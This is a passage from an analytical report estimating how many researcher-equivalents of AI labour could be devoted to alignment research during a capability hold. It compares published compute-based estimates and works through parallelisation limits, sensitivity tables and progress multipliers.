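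- In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold. A huge AI workforce would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.
- Estimates over longer periods find a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because companies reorganise to make use of whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
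- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one would progress 6 times as fast as one whose researchers were all average.
- Researchers need experiments, not chips as such, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.
- Some ways of improving AI need few large experiments, and developers can switch to whichever way suffers least from the shortage.

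A possible objection to the fourth reason is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and efficiency gains don't increase the number of those. Forethought answers that progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of these experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips.

Forethought also finds the low limits implausible. A vast supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and make every part of the process more efficient, so a limit below 10 seems too low to Forethought, and a limit below 30 seems doubtful. Forethought bases this judgement in part on conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

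For a hold, the dispute matters less than it seems. If ρ is 0 rather than −0.2, the limit on the speedup is infinite rather than 32, but 300 times the labour makes research 17 times as fast rather than 8. Forethought makes a similar point about the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt reached a figure in the same range another way. Partly from polls of researchers, he estimated that AI capabilities research would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the chips, which implies that speed grows with labour to the power of 0.6. Multiplying this by his 0.7 for duplicated work gives an exponent of 0.42, so 300 times as many people would make research 11 times as fast. If the same people worked 300 times as fast instead, the 0.7 would not apply, and research would go 31 times as fast.

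All these figures are for capability research with a fixed stock of chips, and alignment research during a hold would differ in two ways. First, it would get many more chips. In Dean's breakdown, moving everything except customer service and monitoring to alignment would raise its share 55-fold. If capacity for alignment experiments rose 55-fold and labour 300-fold, the formula with a ρ of −0.2 would give a speed of about 120, compared with 8 when chips are fixed, because chips and labour would limit each other less if both grew.

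The other difference is that alignment research may depend less on computing capacity, as Greenblatt believes. Lowering α from one half to one fifth raises the speed from 8 to about 51 without any extra chips. But nobody appears to have measured α for alignment. Purely conceptual work needs almost no experiments, while work on a frozen model's own behaviour requires running or retraining a very large model. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, since Wen's best methods came from small models and one of them showed no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.

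Some of Forethought's reasons for optimism also don't apply to a hold. The copies can get faster during a hold, but they can't get much smarter without ending it.

These formulas also overlap. The exponent of 0.5 used so far is close to Greenblatt's combined 0.42, which already includes the effect of a chip shortage. Applying both the 0.5 exponent and Forethought's formula may count the same loss twice.

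### Could anyone measure these limits?

The tendency of copies to pursue similar ideas is the only one of these limits that researchers have observed directly in AI systems doing alignment research. They have estimated the combined effect of duplicated work and harder problems only for software, and they have estimated ρ mostly for industries such as manufacturing. Trammell's ceiling and Soares's claim rest on argument, and McAleese made up the hour of review per paper as an example.

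Even for capability research, Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence on this question. An earlier attempt to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well labour can replace computing capacity in AI research was inconclusive. They also found no data on what share of developers' research spending goes to running AI researchers. They would like companies to publish this figure, along with the share of technical advances that come from AI. Alignment research also lacks an accepted measure of progress to compare with spending.

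Trammell says the ceiling on parallel research has barely been studied, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up training in the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed period. This would show at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

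METR has tested six AI models on this same task, starting from a version that people had already heavily optimised and with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that the models have made only small contributions so far. Because they worked independently, the test doesn't give a value for the exponent.

The contest's history could also help, as Trammell's paper suggests. People made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. If most of those steps didn't depend on each other, a large enough group could have found them all at about the same time. If each one built on the last, extra people would have made little difference.

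To estimate λ for alignment research, a developer could repeat Wen's experiment with more copies. Nine copies cost about $18,000 over five days, so 90 copies would cost about $180,000 and 900 about $1.8 million. The score can't go much above the 0.97 that nine copies reached, so it would be better to compare how long each group takes to reach that score. If 90 copies took half as long as nine, λ for that problem would be about 0.3, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2. If they took a fifth as long, λ would be about 0.7. The developer would still have to guess λ for research that has no score.

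## What do the estimates come to on the same assumptions?

Three of the published estimates are detailed enough to compare in one unit. Finnveden's assumes a coalition that puts all its chips into alignment research. Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could match in October 2025, and Dean forecast how many AI researchers a leading developer would run in early 2027. The Epoch AI and Dean figures cover every kind of work, so the table assigns 3% of each to alignment, which is the share of internal workloads Dean expects alignment to get. The totals and the other conversions below are new calculations from the estimates' inputs.

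| Estimate | Calculation | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, as printed | 15,000 researchers × 15 times human speed | 225,000 |
| Finnveden, recomputed | 46,000 researchers × 15 times human speed | 690,000 |
| Epoch AI | 7 million workers × 3% | 210,000 (12,000 to 9 million) |
| Dean | 300,000 copies × 3% × 20 times human speed × 3 | 540,000 |

The recomputed figure corrects Finnveden's footnote by using an eight-hour day throughout. The final 3 in Dean's row accounts for his copies running 24 hours a day. The range in Epoch AI's row is 3% of its 90% interval. All the totals are based on eight hours of work every day of the year, so assuming a 40-hour week would raise them by 40%.

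Applying the 3% to Epoch AI's count is somewhat questionable, because that count covers chips that serve users and Dean's share covers internal work. But 3% of OpenAI's inference chips was about 1.3% of all its chips, and Dean's share comes to a similar 1.4% of the total.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The three methods use very different inputs, so their totals, which fall between 210,000 and 690,000, support each other less than they seem to. Finnveden gives alignment 33 times the share of tokens used in the other two rows. Dean assumes far fewer tokens per hour of human work. His copies write 230 tokens per second and think about 20 times as fast as a human, which implies about 41,000 tokens per hour of human work. Finnveden uses 360,000, and Epoch AI's median implies 340,000.

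The next table shows all three estimates recalculated with a 3% share and 340,000 tokens per human hour. The last column also assumes 480,000 H100-equivalents for each.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Tokens per day | Same share and conversion rate | Same chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | 1 million | 2 trillion | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| Dean | 400,000 | 6 trillion | 66,000 | 79,000 |
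| Epoch AI | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 210,000 | 210,000 |

The estimates differ more when they use the same assumptions. In the first table, the highest total was about 3 times the lowest. With the same share and conversion rate, it is nearly 10 times the lowest, and with the same chips, it is 20 times.

Most of the remaining difference comes from model size. Finnveden's model has 11 trillion parameters and Dean's has 10 trillion, while Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion for each token. (Dean gets more tokens per chip than Finnveden partly because he assumes lower numerical precision and chips with extra memory bandwidth.) Nobody knows how large a near-automation model will be. If it took as much compute to run as Finnveden's, Epoch AI's estimate of 210,000 would fall to about 11,000.

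The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates that AI worldwide could do the work of 6.8 million people in early 2026. That is almost the same as Epoch AI's 7 million for OpenAI alone, but OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of the 6.8 million would be 680,000 to 1 million workers, and 3% of that is 20,000 to 31,000 researcher-equivalents.

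01.me allows 57.6 million tokens for a 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour. Finnveden uses the same rate, so it doesn't explain why 01.me gets so much less work from the same chips. But one of 01.me's methods estimates how many AI employees could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay the main AI providers. This measures what people currently buy, and the chips could produce more. The post also assumes that cloud services keep half their capacity spare for busy periods.

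The estimates also all assume that the AI does the work as well as a human researcher, so their agreement can't confirm that it does. Finnveden assumes this by definition, and Dean assumes that the model of early 2027 is about as good as a median human researcher. Epoch AI thinks its method will become more meaningful as models learn to do more tasks. It would then treat the count as a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since AI would also do things that no human can.

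None of these authors appears to have published a new count, and Dean's estimate of 300,000 copies still dates from April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will reach certain milestones, and the new dates are slightly earlier. One milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In November, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

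### A low, a central and a high case

The formula for researcher-equivalents has four inputs. The central case uses the values behind Epoch AI's estimate of 210,000. The pessimistic case sets every input at the pessimistic end of a plausible range, and the optimistic case sets every input at the optimistic end.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion | 19 trillion | 100 trillion |
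| Alignment share of those tokens | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Tokens per human hour | 1 million | 340,000 | 30,000 |
| Quality discount | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Researcher-equivalents** | **1,250** | **210,000** | **83 million** |
| Multiple of a field of 600 | 2 | 350 | 140,000 |

The central case falls in the middle of the published estimates, but it is not necessarily the most likely. It uses a quality discount of 1 because the estimates do, though the experiments with AI researchers support that value only for problems with a score. With a discount of 0.1, the central case would supply 21,000 researcher-equivalents, still 35 times the number of people McAleese counted.

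The high case is 67,000 times the low one, but the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 90% interval, symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval runs from about 19,000 to 5.4 million, a factor of about 280. The ranges are too rough for this to be a real confidence interval, and the errors may not be independent. For instance, a larger model would probably produce fewer tokens a day but need fewer of them for each hour of work.

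### Which inputs matter most?

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, gives this ranking:

| Input | Range | Researcher-equivalents | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per human hour | 30,000 to 1 million | 2.4 million to 71,000 | 33 |
| Alignment share | 1% to 20% | 70,000 to 1.4 million | 20 |
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion to 100 trillion | 110,000 to 1.1 million | 10 |
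| Quality discount | 0.1 to 1 | 21,000 to 210,000 | 10 |

The conversion rate ranks first and has the least research behind it. But the quality discount is more relevant to someone worried that the central case is too high. It ties for last only because it can't go above 1. It can cut the central case to a tenth, whereas the worst values of the conversion rate and the alignment share cut it to about a third. For some research, the discount could be well below 0.1.

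A single value for quality also hides how little conceptual research might get done. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects conceptual research to be the hardest to evaluate. Suppose, using invented values, that half of the 210,000 do empirical research at a discount of 0.5 and half do conceptual research at 0.05. The total would be about 58,000 researcher-equivalents, but only about 5,000 of them would be doing conceptual work.

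The alignment share is the input a developer controls most directly, and 3% assumes the developer is carrying on as normal. Under Dean's breakdown, a developer in a capability hold would have 9 to 19% of all its chips left for AI researchers working on alignment, after customers, monitoring and experiments. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in October 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of nearly 15 workers per H100-equivalent, that share could have run between 1.4 million and 3 million researcher-equivalents, or 7 to 14 times the central case.

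The rules of the hold could prevent this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as its simplest option, that the government mandate a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. One suggested way to enforce the pause is to require companies to use all their computing capacity for inference. If the rule allowed only inference for customers, alignment research would get no computing capacity. If it also allowed internal inference, the AI researchers could run, but they couldn't do experiments that involved training a model.

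### Newer chip counts

The number of tokens per day is the easiest input to update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 million to 2.19 million) and that about half of its 2025 capacity went to inference. Together, these figures imply 1.8 times as many inference chips as the October estimate, which would raise the central case to about 380,000.

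The same source gives medians for four other developers. The last column assumes that each also uses half its chips for inference, gets as much work from a chip as OpenAI does, and gives alignment 3%.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 380,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 350,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 260,000 |
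| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | 220,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 620,000 | 130,000 |

Choosing a different developer changes the result by less than a factor of three. Waiting a year changes it more, because the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

Finnveden's hardware figure is also out of date. A quarter of the world's chips was about a million H100-equivalents in early 2023, and would be about 5 million by Epoch AI's May 2026 count of 20 million. With five times as many chips, the coalition could generate only about 2.2 times as many tokens, enough for 1.5 million researcher-equivalents. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would train a model about 2.2 times as large, so each token would take 2.2 times as much compute to generate.

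The estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI may be too high, because Google, probably the world's largest producer of tokens, seems to generate fewer. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second in 2026, very likely counting input as well as output. If its models process 8 input tokens for each one they generate, as Epoch AI assumes, Google's output is about 11 trillion tokens a day. With that output, the central case would give about 120,000 researcher-equivalents. But Google's figure reflects what its users requested, which may be much less than its chips could generate.

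### What the same money would buy

You can avoid guessing a conversion rate by starting from what AI research has cost. If every point of their score took equal effort, the nine copies of Claude in Wen's experiment did roughly 45 researcher-days of work for $18,000, or $400 per researcher-day. Anthropic puts the cost at $22 for each hour a copy worked, including the chips for training experiments.

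Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At $400 per researcher-day, 3% of that would pay for about 8,200 researcher-equivalents working every day, a twenty-fifth of the 210,000 in the central case. All 210,000 would cost about $31 billion a year, or three quarters of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending.

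The gap is partly because the $400 includes the cost of experiments, which the token-based estimates leave out. The $400 may also reflect the prices customers pay for tokens, which are probably higher than a developer's own costs. On the other hand, the copies worked on a carefully prepared problem with a score, so a researcher-day of open-ended work would presumably cost more. The estimate of 8,200 has the advantage of being based on research that AI systems actually did, and it would still be 14 times the size of today's field.

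### From labour to progress

The central case gives a field of 600 people 350 times as much labour as it has now. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, research would go √350, or about 19, times as fast. If a tenth of the work stays at human pace, the progress multiplier is:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 19) ≈ 7

For a field of 2,000, the same AI workforce is 105 times today's labour. Research goes about 10 times as fast before allowing for the slow tasks, and about 5 times after. The choice of baseline therefore makes little difference to the multiplier, even though it changes the ratio of AI to human labour more than threefold.

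The same calculation for the other cases, with a field of 600 and counting the humans' own labour, gives:

| Case | Researcher-equivalents from AI | Multiplier if all the work speeds up | Multiplier if a tenth stays at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,250 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Central, with a quality discount of 0.1 | 21,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Central | 210,000 | 19 | 7 |
| High | 83 million | 370 | 9.8 |

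The high case has 67,000 times as much AI labour as the low one, but research goes only about 6 times as fast, because Amdahl's law limits the multiplier to 10.

On the same assumptions, the central multiplier depends far more on the share of work that stays at human pace than on the conversion rate or the exponent. The multiplier is 16 if that share is 1% and 3 if the share is 30%. It varies only between 5.5 and 8.8 across the conversion rate's whole range, and it rises from 5.4 to 8.7 as the exponent goes from 0.4 to 0.7.

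Serial speed also matters less if some of the work stays at human pace. If the 210,000 researcher-equivalents were 21,000 researchers working at 10 times human pace, research would go 59 times as fast instead of 19. With a tenth of the work at human pace, the same change would raise the multiplier only from 7 to 9.

*AI 2027* forecasts even less progress from each AI worker. Dean's 300,000 copies run day and night at 20 times human speed, which amounts to 18 million researcher-equivalents if you count all of them rather than 3%. His table pairs them with a progress multiplier of 4 for capability research. In the scenario itself, 200,000 copies match 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. They also make progress only 4 times as fast, because coding has diminishing returns and other parts of research slow progress down.

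A few months later in the scenario, progress is 10 times as fast, and removing the human researchers would still slow it by half. By September 2027, 300,000 copies that are each better than any human at AI research think 50 times as fast as people, and progress is about 50 times as fast. One copy's speed would account for all of that, so the other 299,999 seem to add very little. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a shortage of chips for experiments, which may be less of a problem for alignment research.

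These numbers come from a story about capability research, and nobody has measured them. But if AI labour is nearly unlimited and progress is only 4 times as fast, about a quarter of the work must still go at its old pace. If that share were a quarter instead of a tenth in the central case for alignment, the multiplier would be about 3.4.

Interviews could improve the estimate of that share. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers each chose a capabilities project that had taken them at least a month. They then discussed how much faster it would have gone at a company with plenty of AI workers, each 30 times as fast as a person. Alignment researchers could answer the same question about their own projects, separately for experiments and conceptual work.
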